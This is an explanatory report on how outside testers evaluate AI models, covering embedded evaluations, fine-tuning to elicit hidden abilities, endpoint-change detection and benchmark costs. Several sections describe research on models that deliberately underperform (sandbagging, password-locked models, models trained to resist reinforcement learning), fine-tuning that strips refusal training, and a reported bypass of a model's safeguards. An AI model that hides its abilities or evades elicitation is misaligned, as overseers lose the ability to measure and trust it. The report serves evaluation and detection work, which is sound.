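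Steph Batalis, of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, recommends asking of any evaluation what it measured and which claims that supports (*What Did We Actually Measure?*, 2026). These questions are easier to apply to Apollo's pilot at OpenAI because the pilot is built around claims. One claim is that models have not attempted subversion during internal use, meaning that they haven't tried to undermine their own or their successors' safeguards. A single clear attempt in the logs would refute it. If Apollo finds none, the strength of its conclusion will depend on the quality of the logs and the search.

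The claim that training did not encourage subversion is much harder to test. Apollo admits that nobody knows how much corrective training is acceptable before a developer starts teaching a model to hide its reasoning. Even access to every training record wouldn't settle the question without a standard to judge the records by.

The objection doesn't defeat Apollo's case, because without access, outsiders can't examine claims about training or internal use at all. But readers should judge an embedded assessment by its methods and findings, and give no credit for the access alone. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) similarly concedes that the work may achieve little if evaluators lack access or resources, or if their findings have little influence on decisions.

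Deeper access also makes results harder to repeat. Any customer can rerun a public benchmark on the released model while the endpoint still serves it. Only a few people can test a pre-release checkpoint, and the developer may not keep it available. An embedded evaluator may investigate a lead using internal logs and conversations with staff that no second team will see. Charnock and colleagues consider lasting access to the same model important for independent replication, partly because developers then find it harder to select their best runs.

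Developers could keep the tested checkpoint and let another evaluator repeat the main tests. For training runs, Apollo suggests that evaluators could write a fixed set of tests for developers to run on their own checkpoints, and developers would send back the full records. That would be easier to repeat than an open-ended investigation. But evaluators couldn't change the tests partway through to follow up an unexpected result, and they would have to trust the developer to run the tests properly.

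## What can a public fine-tuning service reveal about a closed model?

Testers without a private agreement can sometimes fine-tune a closed model as well as query it, because some providers sell access to a fine-tuning API. The customer uploads example requests, each paired with the answer the model should give, and chooses a few settings, such as the number of training passes through the examples. The provider trains the model on its own servers and gives the customer a private version to query. Google Cloud's *Tune Gemini models by using supervised fine-tuning* describes these steps for Gemini models, with an optional automatic evaluation at the end.

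Customers don't receive even the parameters the training adds, and they usually can't write their own training objective, the formula that defines what counts as a better answer. They also can't switch off the provider's screening of their examples. A public service therefore gives somewhat less than the grey-box access Charnock and colleagues describe, which includes unfiltered fine-tuning.

Providers sell fine-tuning services for adapting models to routine work. Google Cloud recommends supervised fine-tuning for tasks with fairly simple, well-defined outputs, such as classifying texts. A tester can use the same services to find out whether a model can do more than its answers to ordinary prompts suggest.

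### Why training can find what prompts miss

Training changes a model's weights, so it can change what the model does by default, whereas a prompt changes only the input. Supervised fine-tuning adjusts the weights to make each example answer more probable. If a model already has an ability but rarely uses it, a small adjustment may be enough to bring it out. One worked example can't teach a model to program, so a quick gain from a little training suggests that earlier tests hadn't fully elicited an ability the model already had.

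A model may fail to show an ability because it refuses the request. Outside researchers have found that fine-tuning can weaken a model's refusal training. A model may also underperform on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. To test whether training can reverse sandbagging, researchers need to know what ability a model is hiding, so they build models with a known hidden ability.

Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues introduced the standard design in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (2024). They trained a model to answer well when the prompt contained a password and to imitate a much weaker model otherwise. They then tried different methods of recovering the good answers without the password. Since the password reveals the model's full ability, they could measure how much of it each method recovered.

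One good example was often enough to recover most of the hidden performance on tasks with long answers, such as writing code or solving maths problems. Multiple-choice questions needed a few hundred examples, perhaps because a one-letter answer carries so little information. Training on one subject often unlocked others, even when the researchers had locked each subject with a different password.

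Those models had about 7 billion parameters and are now very old, but later work supports the main result. *The Elicitation Game* (Hofstätter et al., 2025) compared several methods on password-locked models and on models protected by circuit breaking, a technique that diverts the model's internal activity each time it runs. Both prompting and fine-tuning could recover hidden abilities on multiple-choice questions, but only fine-tuning recovered them on coding tasks. The paper recommended fine-tuning, which *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026) still describes as the most widely adopted approach.

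### Recovering an ability without knowing it was hidden

Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, made the test more realistic. One team prepared five models, two of which hid abilities, and a second team had to find those two. The second team first used prompts, transcripts and measurements of the models' activations, and judged only one of the five correctly. When it could train the models, it judged two correctly.

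The training worked better than that result suggests. Training on a single correct example recovered the full hidden performance of both sandbagging models. The team missed one of them, Oak, because they ran out of time to set up training for tasks that use tools. Oak underperformed only on a set of hacking exercises, and a later experiment raised its score on them by 35 percentage points.

Oak's password raised the same score by only 13 points. The other 22 points must have come from something else, such as learning from the example or ordinary ability that the original prompts hadn't brought out. Training also raised the scores of models that weren't hiding any ability. One gained 10 points on GPQA Diamond, and the team wrongly kept suspecting it. Part of such a gain may be luck, because the team chose the stage of training that scored best on the test itself. In noughts and crosses, most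 models won nearly every game after training because their opponent always played the same way, so they could copy the winning moves.

A rise in score after training is therefore weak evidence of sandbagging. That matters less to a tester who wants to know what a model can do, regardless of why it scored lower before. But the tester has to check that the trained model can handle new questions, because a model can also raise its score by memorising answers.

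### When training fails

Poor examples limit what training can recover. When Greenblatt and colleagues trained their locked models on answers from Llama 7B, a weak model, they did better than Llama 7B but often far worse than they could with the password. The same problem could arise if a frontier model's hidden ability exceeds that of anyone who could write the examples. Taylor and colleagues add that examples from another model may disrupt how a reasoning model thinks, and that nobody may be able to write an ideal answer for open-ended research.

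Training on the wrong task can also fail to unlock a hidden ability. Examples from other tasks did almost nothing to unlock Oak's hacking ability, but they did unlock Cedar, the other sandbagging model, which underperformed much more broadly. Greenblatt and colleagues had similarly found that examples from a subject they had never locked did little to unlock the others. Training models to stop refusing didn't help in the auditing game either. It had worked in some earlier studies, but those often used training examples closer to the tests.

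The training examples that best bring out a dangerous ability resemble the dangerous task, so a public fine-tuning service is likely to reject them during screening. A tester can upload harmless examples from a related field instead, but these may have no effect if the model underperforms only on the dangerous task.

If testers have no good examples but can recognise a good answer, they can use reinforcement learning instead. In one of several versions that Greenblatt and colleagues tried, the model attempted 640 problems per round, and the researchers trained it on the best 64 answers. A locked model that gets 10% of the problems right supplies 64 correct answers, but one that gets 1% right supplies only about six, so the other 58 are wrong answers picked at random. The method recovered most of the coding ability but worked less well on maths, where the locked model was imitating a very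 weak model and rarely produced a correct answer. *Exploration Hacking* (Jang, Falck and colleagues, 2026) found that reinforcement learning failed on some models trained to resist it, but supervised fine-tuning on good examples quickly recovered the ability.

Naturally hidden abilities may be harder to recover than locked ones. In a small experiment by Greenblatt and colleagues, models locked from the start of training needed two to four times as many examples to recover their abilities as models locked afterwards. Taylor and colleagues also warn that a model with its own reasons to underperform might adapt to attempts to elicit its abilities, unlike a password-locked model.

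### Editing the model instead

Researchers with access to a model's internals can avoid some of these problems. In *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities*, Le, Tan and Williams-King (2026) compared a model's activations when it answered honestly with those when it underperformed. They found a direction along which the activations differed, then set the value along that direction to its honest level. In one small model, the value was −28 when the model underperformed and +68 when it answered honestly. Setting it to zero recovered only 26% of the hidden performance, while setting it to +68 recovered at least 90%.

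The method matched fine-tuning on eleven password-locked models and needed no training or correct answers. It didn't work on circuit-broken models, apparently because their later layers disrupt the edited activations again. It also recovered only 44% of the gap on one model that Hofstätter and colleagues had released.

No public fine-tuning service gives a customer this kind of control. *A Causal Model for Locating and Unlocking Sandbagging in Model Organisms* (2026) notes that similar edits require access to the weights, and anyone with that access can already use supervised fine-tuning. For a customer, ordinary fine-tuning therefore remains the strongest of these tested methods, and its results depend on which examples the provider accepts.

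| Method | Recovered hidden ability | Failed or fell short | Open to customers? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | Some multiple-choice tests | Cedar; locked coding ability | Yes |
| Supervised training on the tested task | Both sandbagging models in the auditing game; most of Greenblatt's tasks | When examples were poor | Yes, if the examples pass screening |
| Supervised training on other tasks | Cedar | Oak | Yes |
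| Reinforcement learning | Most of the coding ability in Greenblatt's test | Very weak starting point; models trained to resist | On few models |
| Editing activations | Eleven password-locked models | Circuit-broken models | No |

### OpenAI's worst-case training of gpt-oss

Developers can train their own models with far fewer restrictions than a public fine-tuning service imposes. OpenAI did so when it adversarially trained gpt-oss before releasing the model in August 2025. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) assumed a skilled attacker with specialist data and at least a million dollars' worth of computing. Wallace and colleagues used OpenAI's best internal training methods and reduced refusals to nearly zero without lowering the model's general ability.

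The training greatly improved some biology results. The released model scored zero on a set of long-form questions about biological threats because it always refused, while the trained version beat the human expert baseline of about 20%. The trained version still did worse than the experts at finding faults in laboratory protocols, even though OpenAI had added training data for that skill. It beat OpenAI's o3 by one point on one of the company's four internal biology tests and did worse on the other three. On four outside tests from SecureBio, the two models scored about the same on average.

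The training made little difference in cybersecurity. Scores on professional-level hacking challenges rose by less than the margin of error. In simulated networks, where an attack takes many steps, every model scored zero without hints. Wallace and colleagues attribute most of the biology improvement to ending refusals and training the model to use a web browser. The original model had never refused the cybersecurity tasks, and browsing rarely helped with them. Most failures came from general weaknesses, such as giving up too early, and gpt-oss had already had extensive training for that kind of work.

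Fine-tuning thus helped most where something was holding the model back. A customer who fine-tunes a closed model would probably see the same pattern with smaller gains, because they have fewer tools and less control than OpenAI did.

OpenAI's safety advisory group concluded that the trained versions did not reach the company's "High" risk level in either field, according to the *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025). In biology, "High" means that a model can give novices meaningful help in creating known threats. The conclusion applies only to the training OpenAI tried, and Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that more data, better tools or further training on raw text might have produced a more capable model.

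The study also compared gpt-oss with other downloadable models, which had no such training. Because the training gave gpt-oss an advantage, OpenAI could be fairly confident that any model that still scored higher was more capable on that test. When gpt-oss scored higher, the extra training could have been the reason.

### METR's review of the method

METR reviewed OpenAI's method but did not run the experiments itself. Its reviewers read an early draft, a description of the training data, and transcripts from a trial on another model, o4-mini. OpenAI limited the review to suggestions it could carry out within 14 business days, mainly about elicitation and extra tests. METR did not assess whether OpenAI should release gpt-oss, or what an attacker could do with more resources than OpenAI had assumed.

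METR made 17 recommendations and marked six as urgent. One was to report refusal rates before and after training and to separate refusals from genuine failures. OpenAI responded with results for a version trained only to stop refusing, which let readers see how much of the gain came from that step. METR also asked for training data closer to ProtocolQA, a test of finding errors in laboratory protocols. ProtocolQA was the only one of four biology tests on which o3 had not beaten the experts, so it could have decided the risk rating. OpenAI added the data and fixed faults in the test that had inflated earlier scores.

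According to METR, OpenAI carried out five of the urgent recommendations and part of the sixth, which asked for clear criteria for the "High" rating. OpenAI told METR that it had set internal thresholds in advance for biology and chemistry, but OpenAI didn't share them. Readers can see how far training raised the scores, but not how close the scores came to the level that would have changed the rating. OpenAI had one reference removed from METR's published account, which supports the elicitation work more strongly than the final judgement.

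The model card gives the total as nine of the 17 recommendations, but METR's table adds up to eight. The difference may be the recommendation that OpenAI partly addressed, which METR didn't count as implemented in its table.

### Which models customers can still train

Since that study, OpenAI has been closing its public fine-tuning service. It stopped accepting new organisations on 7 May 2026. From 2 July, it also excluded existing organisations that hadn't used a fine-tuned model in the previous 60 days. The remaining customers can start new training jobs until 6 January 2027.

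The models on offer were already old. In *OpenAI is winding down the fine-tuning API and platform*, a thread on the company's forum, a customer reported that only GPT-4.1 models were open to supervised training and only o4-mini to reinforcement learning. OpenAI's *Deprecations* lists a shutdown date of 23 October 2026 for fine-tuned versions of o4-mini, and 14 January 2027 for GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, their "mini" versions and everything customers have trained from them. Someone who trains GPT-4.1 on the last possible day will have about eight days to test the result, unless they can arrange dedicated capacity. OpenAI recommends a GPT-6 model as the replacement.

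Microsoft also sells access to OpenAI's models through its Foundry platform. In February 2026 it extended support for fine-tuning GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini for existing customers (davevoutila, *Announcing extended support for Fine Tuning gpt-4o and gpt-4o-mini*, 2026). An ordinary Foundry user can train a model but needs a more privileged role to deploy it for queries. The platform also offers several downloadable models, including gpt-oss-20b and Llama 3.3 70B, which Microsoft added in late 2025. Testers with suitable computers can train those themselves, without a provider's screening.

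Google still offers supervised fine-tuning for Gemini models, and a second method that trains them on customers' preferences between answers. The available models have included Gemini 3.5 Flash and the older Gemini 2.5 Pro. Google's service is a better option than OpenAI's for testers starting now, but Google may not accept examples about pathogens or cyberattacks.

### A partial substitute for a helpful-only model

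Suppose a closed model gets 30% of a set of biology questions right with good prompts and 55% after fine-tuning on examples that include none of the test questions. This shows that the model can reach about 55% when trained this way. Unless the tester also counted refusals before and after fine-tuning, they can't tell how much of the 25-point gain came from fewer refusals, better use of existing knowledge, or new learning. Any filters at the provider's endpoint may be lowering both scores.

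Charnock and colleagues say fine-tuning gives a more reliable upper bound on capability. That makes sense as an estimate of what an attacker with no better data or training methods could achieve. But the 55% is still a lower bound on what the weights can do, as any capability score is.

If fine-tuning doesn't raise the score, the tester learns much less. The model may lack the ability, the examples may have been poor, or the provider may have rejected the ones that would have worked. Training can also make a model worse. In the auditing game, training models to stop refusing lowered their scores on most tasks. Testers should therefore use the higher of the fine-tuned score and the best prompted score as the lower bound on the model's ability.

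If the developer supplies a helpful-only model, the tester doesn't have to get dangerous examples past a screen, and the model can be a version of the current one. Public fine-tuning can replace it only where a provider sells training for the model being tested and accepts suitable examples. In December 2026, a tester with an active OpenAI fine-tuning account could still make this comparison between GPT-4.1 and some Gemini models. For GPT-6, the tester would have to ask OpenAI for private access.

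## Does a public endpoint keep serving the same model?

A tester who reruns a benchmark in July to check a score from June needs the endpoint to serve the same system both times. But the provider may have kept the model name and changed the weights, the system prompt, the filters, the routing between models, or how much the model reasons by default.

Some of these changes are accidents. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) mentions three incidents in 2025 in which xAI's Grok ran on X with a modified system prompt because of rogue employees or bad updates. Also in 2025, faults in Anthropic's infrastructure degraded Claude's answers for weeks before anyone noticed. At their peak, they affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4.

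Other changes are product decisions. *Viral BridgeBench Post Claims Claude Opus 4.6 Was ‘Nerfed’* (Okoth, 2026) reports that Anthropic set Claude Opus 4.6's default reasoning effort to medium after releasing the model. A tester who relied on the default before and after that change would have tested the model at two different effort settings.

When a model's weights are downloadable, many companies sell access to it, and each can choose its own settings, including numerical precision. Quantisation, which stores each weight in fewer bits, makes the model cheaper to run but slightly changes its answers. *API-TAIL* (Mei, Tian et al., 2026) lists 21 endpoints that served Qwen3.8-27B through the reseller OpenRouter. Providers declared 8-bit weights for ten of them, 4-bit for three and 16-bit for two, and didn't state the precision of the other six.

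### What a version name fixes

Some model names, such as "claude-sonnet-4-5-20250929", refer to one fixed version, often called a snapshot. Others, such as "claude-sonnet-4-5", are aliases that point to the newest version. In 2025, Anthropic's *Models overview* said aliases typically moved to a new snapshot within a week of its release, so tests run two weeks apart under the same alias could involve different weights.

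A name without a date isn't always an alias. Anthropic's model names have had no date since the 4.6 generation, but Anthropic says each one still refers to a fixed snapshot. In the Chinese edition of its documentation, *模型 ID 与版本管理*, Anthropic guarantees that the model behind such a name won't change while the name is in use.

That guarantee covers the "claude-fable-5" model but not the safeguard classifiers, which run separately. Anthropic says it has been revising the classifiers since Fable 5's launch, so seconds0's *Fable 5 Safety-Classifier False-Positive Measurement* warns that its block rates may differ if measured again.

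### Fable 5 before and after its suspension

On 12 June 2026, three days after Fable 5's launch, the US government imposed export controls on it. The government had learned that Amazon researchers had bypassed the model's safeguards and got it to identify software vulnerabilities. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality, so it suspended the model for everyone.

Fable 5 returned on 1 July with a new classifier. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that the classifier blocks Amazon's technique over 99% of the time, but also flags harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging. The announcement describes no change to the weights.

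BridgeMind, which runs the coding benchmark BridgeBench, then retested the model. Fable 5's debugging score had fallen from 86.2 to 25.9, and many people concluded that the model had become worse. Saxton (2026), in *Judge the whole stack, not the model card*, gives a different explanation, based on a report by the news site Decrypt. Only three of the twelve tasks had reached Fable 5. The classifier had rerouted the other nine to Opus 4.8, and the benchmark scored every reroute as zero.

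The figures are slightly inconsistent. If each task counts equally and has a maximum of 100, a model that receives three of twelve tasks can score at most 25. The tasks may have been weighted unequally, or the scoring may have included a bonus. If the weights were close to equal, Fable 5 got nearly full marks on the tasks it received.

Rerouting is enough to explain the fall. A model that averaged 86.2 on the three tasks and got zero on the rest would have scored about 21.6 overall, which is below the actual result. The re-run is therefore not evidence that the weights had become worse.

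However, it can't establish that the weights were unchanged, as paddo suggests it did. Three-quarters of the tasks were rerouted, so the weights' own score could be anywhere from 25.9 to 100. Even three perfect results are weak evidence, because a model that solves 70% of such tasks would solve three out of three about a third of the time (0.7³), and one that solves only 37% would do so about one time in 20. The three tasks were also the ones the classifier let through, so they may not be typical of the twelve. Anthropic's guarantee about version names is better evidence that the weights were unchanged.

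Mercor, a company that builds AI benchmarks, provides a larger comparison using its software test, APEX-SWE. Its *Claude Fable 5 tops APEX-SWE with a 20-point lead* (2026) reports that Fable 5 scored 65.5%, with a margin of error of 6.2 points. Mercor's *Fable 5 is back. Here's what changed* reports 54.8% after the model's return. If the second score has a similar margin, the margin for the difference is about 8.8 points, so the 10.7-point drop is unlikely to be due to chance.

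Almost all of the drop was in the half of the test on diagnosing faults, where scores fell from 69.7% to 50.3%. Scores for building and connecting systems fell only from 61.3% to 59.3%. On a separate test of professional office work, Fable 5 scored 43.6% before and 43.3% after. A filter that misclassifies debugging as hacking would be expected to produce this pattern, whereas worse weights would probably have lowered the other scores too. The June test took place before launch, so the set-up may also have differed in other ways.

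Mercor doesn't report how many tasks the classifier rerouted. In June, Opus 4.8 was 26 points behind Fable 5 on diagnosing faults. If each extra reroute lowered a task's score by 26 points on average, about 74% of the fault-diagnosis tasks would have had to go to Opus 4.8 to produce the 19.3-point drop. If rerouted tasks scored zero, about 28% would have been enough. A count of the rerouted tasks would show which figure is closer.

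### Detecting a change from outside

Rerunning a benchmark is the simplest way to look for a change, but both runs have to use the same tasks. In April 2026, BridgeMind announced that Opus 4.6 had been "nerfed", citing a 15-point drop in its accuracy on a hallucination test. The computer scientist Paul Calcraft pointed out that the first run had six tasks and the second had thirty. Okoth reports that the score on the six shared tasks fell by only 2.2 points, mostly because of a single fabrication.

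Scores also vary when nothing has changed. Product Compass, which publishes a bug-fixing benchmark with a maximum of 105 points, ran 36 configurations three times each at identical settings. Scores differed between runs by more than 2 points for 17 configurations and by more than 5 points for two.

Comparing the answers themselves is more sensitive than comparing scores, because a change to a model can alter its wording without altering how many questions it gets right. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, developed a statistical test for this. The tester collects several answers to each prompt from the endpoint and from a reference, such as the published weights. The test then compares pairs of answers to the same prompt, position by position, and counts the matches. If both sources are the same model, a pair with one answer from each should match about as often as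 a pair from a single source. The test statistic is

average matches within the reference + average matches within the endpoint − 2 × average matches between them

The tester can shuffle the answers between the two groups many times, recalculating the value each time, to see how large it could get by chance.

With 25 prompts and ten answers per prompt from each source, the test detected quantised and watermarked models with a median power of 77.4%, where power is the probability of detecting a real change. It was much worse at distinguishing 16-bit weights from 32-bit ones. It nearly always detected when one model had replaced another, except within the Llama family, where power fell to about 75% for some pairs.

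Gao and colleagues applied the test to 31 endpoints for Meta's Llama models in summer 2024, and each audit cost less than $1. Eleven endpoints differed from the weights Meta had published. Perplexity's version of Llama 3 8B differed from the published weights about as much as GPT-3.5 Turbo, a different company's model, did. A difference in wording doesn't necessarily mean a difference in ability, though. On a coding test, the amount by which two endpoints' outputs differed was only moderately related to the gap in their accuracy.

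A provider could also send only some requests to a cheaper model, which is harder to detect. Mei and colleagues simulated this with 200 requests, taking 10% of the answers from another model. The test by Gao and colleagues, which they had adjusted to allow for hosts' legitimate settings, had no power to detect the substitution. A later test had none either. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) describes that test as comparing each answer from the endpoint with about 100 from a local copy of the model.

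Mei and colleagues' method also needs the claimed model's weights. The tester runs the model locally to calculate how surprising each answer would be if that model had written it. An honest host's settings, such as a higher temperature (which makes word choice more random), tend to shift the surprise of all the answers together. The method corrects for that shift and then counts the answers that are still extremely surprising. With 200 requests, it detected a 10% substitution with a median power of 0.99 across 16 combinations of models and settings, for under $0.16 per audit. But in one combination, where the substitute was the previous release of the same model, power never rose above 0.07 with up to 400 requests.

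Outsiders don't have a closed model's weights to use as a reference, but they can use answers they saved earlier from the same endpoint, which are enough for the test by Gao and colleagues. Chauvin and colleagues offer a cheaper method. At temperature zero, a model should always choose its most likely next token, but if two tokens are almost tied, tiny numerical variations can make it alternate between them. A small change to the weights usually breaks the tie. The tester sends many short prompts three times each to find ones that produce these near-ties, then checks a few of those regularly.

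Each check uses five prompts, with three samples of each. If an unchanged model gives two answers equally often, all three samples will still be the same 25% of the time. Chauvin and colleagues therefore averaged over prompts and counted only changes that lasted at least four days. They monitored 53 endpoints for 23 days and found eight such changes. One matched a public notice from the hosting company Together AI, which had redirected requests for Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 to a different model, Ministral-3-14B.

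| Test | Requests to the endpoint | What the tester needs | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues | About 250 | Weights or saved answers | Small changes in precision; partial substitution |
| Mei and colleagues | 200 | The claimed model's weights | Some closely related substitutes |
| Chauvin and colleagues | 15 per check, after a search that often takes over 1,000 | Near-tied prompts; control of temperature; a visible first word | Changes that don't affect the chosen prompts |

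These tests, run with their usual prompts, would probably not detect the July change to Fable 5. Wikipedia passages and random short prompts don't look like hacking, so a stricter cybersecurity filter would still let them through. To detect a retuned filter, a tester needs to send a fixed set of prompts close to what it blocks and count how many are blocked. If a filter stopped 10 of 100 such prompts in June and 25 in July, the rise would be nearly three standard errors.

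A dishonest provider can also evade the tests. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) warns that a provider could recognise benchmark questions and send only those to the advertised model. A positive result doesn't prove dishonesty either. Mei and colleagues' method flagged one host in 79–99% of audits, but that host openly adds its own system prompt.

### Records for a later tester

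Fable 5 was publicly available with its original filters for only three days, so nobody outside Anthropic can now repeat the June 2026 tests under the same conditions. The filters changed again when Fable 5.1 came out in September. According to paddo, its biology safeguards fire 85% less often on harmless questions, and it may now look for vulnerabilities in source code.

The weights also become unavailable when a provider retires a model, as OpenAI plans to do with GPT-4.1 in January 2027. A tester who gets an error message at least knows that the model is gone. But after Together AI's redirect, a tester using the old Mistral name would have received answers from a model twice the size.

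The host can change a score even if the weights and the test script stay the same. In UK AISI's Inspect, the fallback setting works only through Anthropic's own API. On Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's platforms, Inspect ignores the setting and gives a warning. The same script therefore produces a blended score on Anthropic's endpoint and a strict score elsewhere. The two scores differed by nearly 38 points on GPQA Diamond in June.

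A report should give the exact version name, the dates of the first and last requests, the host, and the precision if the host states it. It should also give the system prompt, temperature, reasoning effort, harness version and fallback setting. For each test item, the tester should record whether a filter fired and which model answered. On its own endpoint, Anthropic marks each point in a response where one model took over from another, and records usage separately for each model.

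Testers should also keep the model's full answers and publish them where it is safe. If the system changes before someone tries to replicate a result, these records can help explain why the new score differs. For a closed model, they may also be the only reference a later tester has for detecting a change.

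## How do rate limits, prices and free credits limit what can be measured?

A tester who knows which model is answering still needs enough answers to tell whether two models' scores differ by more than chance. More attempts reduce the chance variation in scores, but they take time and money.

Suppose two models each solve about half of a set of tasks, and a tester wants to detect a true difference of five percentage points. Each attempt either succeeds or fails, so its variance is p(1 − p), where p is the chance of success. This is about 0.25 when p is near 50%, so each model's average over n independent attempts has a variance of about 0.25/n. The variances of the two averages add, so the difference between the averages has a standard error of about √(0.5/n).

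At the 5% level, a difference counts as significant if it is at least 1.96 standard errors from zero. The tester also wants 80% power (the chance of detecting a real difference). An estimate falls more than 0.84 standard errors below the true value 20% of the time, so the true difference has to be 0.84 standard errors above the threshold. Five points must therefore equal 2.80 standard errors:

0.05 = 2.80 × √(0.5/n)

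n = 0.5 × (2.80/0.05)² ≈ 1,570 attempts per model

*evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing evaluations, uses the same kind of approximation. Smaller tests can detect only larger gaps. With one attempt per question, the 198 questions of GPQA Diamond can reliably distinguish two such models only if their scores are at least 14 points apart. With 50 tasks, the gap must be at least 28 points. Scores near 100% vary less, so distinguishing a score of 90% from one of 95% takes about 430 attempts per model.

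Comparing many models takes more attempts per model. Ten models make 45 pairs, and a tester who checks them all will probably find some differences due to chance. *evalci* corrects for this with Holm's method, which sets a stricter threshold when there are more comparisons. With 45 comparisons, the method's strictest step raises the number of attempts needed to about 3,400 per model.

### What 1,570 attempts cost

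The cost of a test is the number of attempts times the cost of each attempt, which depends on how many tokens the model reads and writes. In September 2025, GPT-5 cost $1.25 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens, while Claude Opus 4.1 cost $15 and $75 (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025, *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*). If a short question uses 500 input tokens and 5,000 output tokens, each attempt costs about 5 cents with GPT-5 and 38 cents with Opus 4.1.

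Agents cost much more, because they may read hundreds of thousands of tokens per task. Princeton University's *HAL*, the public leaderboard that grew out of that study, lists the total cost of each run. Dividing that by the number of tasks gives the cost per attempt.

| Test and model | Cost per attempt | Cost of 1,570 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Short question, GPT-5 | $0.05 | $80 |
| Short question, Claude Opus 4.1 | $0.38 | $600 |
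| Web task, GPT-5 with the SeeAct harness | $0.57 | $900 |
| Web task, Claude Sonnet 4 with the Browser-Use harness | $5.26 | $8,250 |
| Software task, Claude Sonnet 4.5 at high effort | $9.28 | $14,600 |
| Software task, Claude Opus 4.1 | $27.03 | $42,400 |

Comparing two models takes this many attempts from each. These prices are over a year old, and prices can change quickly, so a tester should use current ones. By September 2025, for example, OpenAI had cut the price of o3 by 80%. The software figures are also somewhat high, because Kapoor and colleagues didn't subtract the discount for cached input, which is text the provider has already processed.

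The most demanding tasks cost far more. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* reports that METR allowed up to $10,000 per run when it had six models try to speed up an already highly optimised AI training run. At that price, 1,570 attempts would cost up to $15.7 million. Repeating such tasks often enough to measure a five-point difference is too expensive, so testers have to learn more from each run, for example by reading how the model worked.

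### How long a rate limit makes testers wait

A rate limit caps how many requests or tokens a customer can send per minute. Kapoor and colleagues used over 2.5 billion tokens in 21,730 runs, or about 115,000 tokens per run. With the same average, a test of 1,570 attempts would use about 180 million tokens, which would take at least 3 hours at a limit of a million tokens per minute and 30 hours at 100,000. If each attempt used 500,000 tokens, the test would take at least 131 hours at the lower limit, which is most of the week that some outside testers have had before a launch.

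Running tasks in parallel no longer speeds up an evaluation once the tester reaches the provider's rate limit. Kapoor and colleagues used hundreds of virtual machines to cut their evaluations from weeks to hours, but they quickly hit rate limits at every provider. Testers who hit these limits have to run tasks one after another or negotiate special access.

Some providers also limit spending. In 2025, Anthropic's default cap was $5,000 a month even for customers in its highest spending tier, and larger tests needed special approval. $5,000 would pay for about 540 of the software attempts with Sonnet 4.5, so 1,570 attempts would use up nearly three months' allowance.

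Rate limits can also bias a score. If an agent doesn't retry after a rate-limit error, the test may count the attempt as a wrong answer. If this happens to 3% of attempts, a model that should score 50% scores 48.5%, and running more attempts doesn't correct the error. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* describes a sensible safeguard, which is to retry failed requests up to 30 times, review any question that fails every time, and withhold results if persistent failures have affected them.

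### Why repeated attempts don't replace more tasks

The software test in the table has only 50 tasks, so 1,570 attempts would mean about 31 tries at each. These tries aren't independent. If a model has failed a task ten times, it will probably fail the eleventh time too.

*GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values in language models, gives the usual correction, which comes from survey sampling. Let ρ be the correlation between two attempts at the same task. Then k attempts at each of N tasks are worth

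N × k / (1 + ρ(k − 1))

independent attempts. Artificial Analysis runs the 66 tasks of Terminal-Bench 4.0 three times each, making 198 attempts. If ρ is 0.6, they are worth 90 independent ones. With 24 tries per task, the tester would pay for 1,584 attempts and get the equivalent of 107. Even unlimited repeats couldn't take the figure above 110 (66/0.6).

One example suggests that repeated attempts at the same task can be highly correlated. *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026), an article on Hugging Face, reports that an agent's score on a customer-service test can fall from 60% on a single run to 25% when it has to succeed in all eight runs. If the attempts were independent, the score would fall to 1.7% (0.6⁸). The much higher score of 25% means that the agent passes some tasks almost every time and fails others repeatedly.

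Repeats are still useful for measuring this kind of reliability or comparing models on exactly these tasks. But a tester who wants to know how well a model does on software problems in general needs more problems.

Testers can save money by giving both models the same tasks and comparing their scores on each one. A hard task lowers both scores, so much of the effect of difficulty cancels out, though not all of it, because one model's advantage varies from task to task. If the correlation between the two models' results is 0.5, testers need about 785 tasks instead of 1,570.

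Many published margins of error ignore these problems. Miller's *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) found that allowing for groups of related questions could more than triple the standard error on popular tests. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a 2026 study by Messing, which found that typical evaluations report standard errors 40–60% too small. If so, a reported margin of 3 points should be between 5 and 7.5 points.

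### What independent testers spend, and what they cut

The 21,730 runs by Kapoor and colleagues covered nine models and nine benchmarks and cost about $40,000. *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* estimates that repeating them all eight times would cost about $320,000. It also estimates that a single evaluation on PaperBench, which asks an agent to reproduce 20 machine-learning papers, costs about $9,500, so testing six models three times each would cost about $171,000.

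Reasoning models raised the cost of testing early on. In early 2025, Artificial Analysis spent about $5,200 to test 12 reasoning models and about $2,400 to test more than 80 others, according to *Benchmarking Costs Climb*, an article from DeepLearning.AI. That is roughly $430 per reasoning model and under $30 per other model.

When testing is expensive, evaluators often cut repeat runs first. Kapoor and colleagues ran most of their tests only once because of the cost, so they couldn't calculate margins of error from repeated trials. Artificial Analysis varies the number of runs by test. In November 2026 it asked each of 3,000 factual questions once, but ran 40 hard physics problems five times each. More runs partly make up for a small test, though 40 problems can't represent physics as well as 400 could.

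Testers also cut tasks and models. Kapoor and colleagues used 50 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified. They left Claude Opus 4.1 out of their web test because they expected running it to cost about $20,000. Princeton University has since paused adding models to the leaderboard while the team works on measuring reliability.

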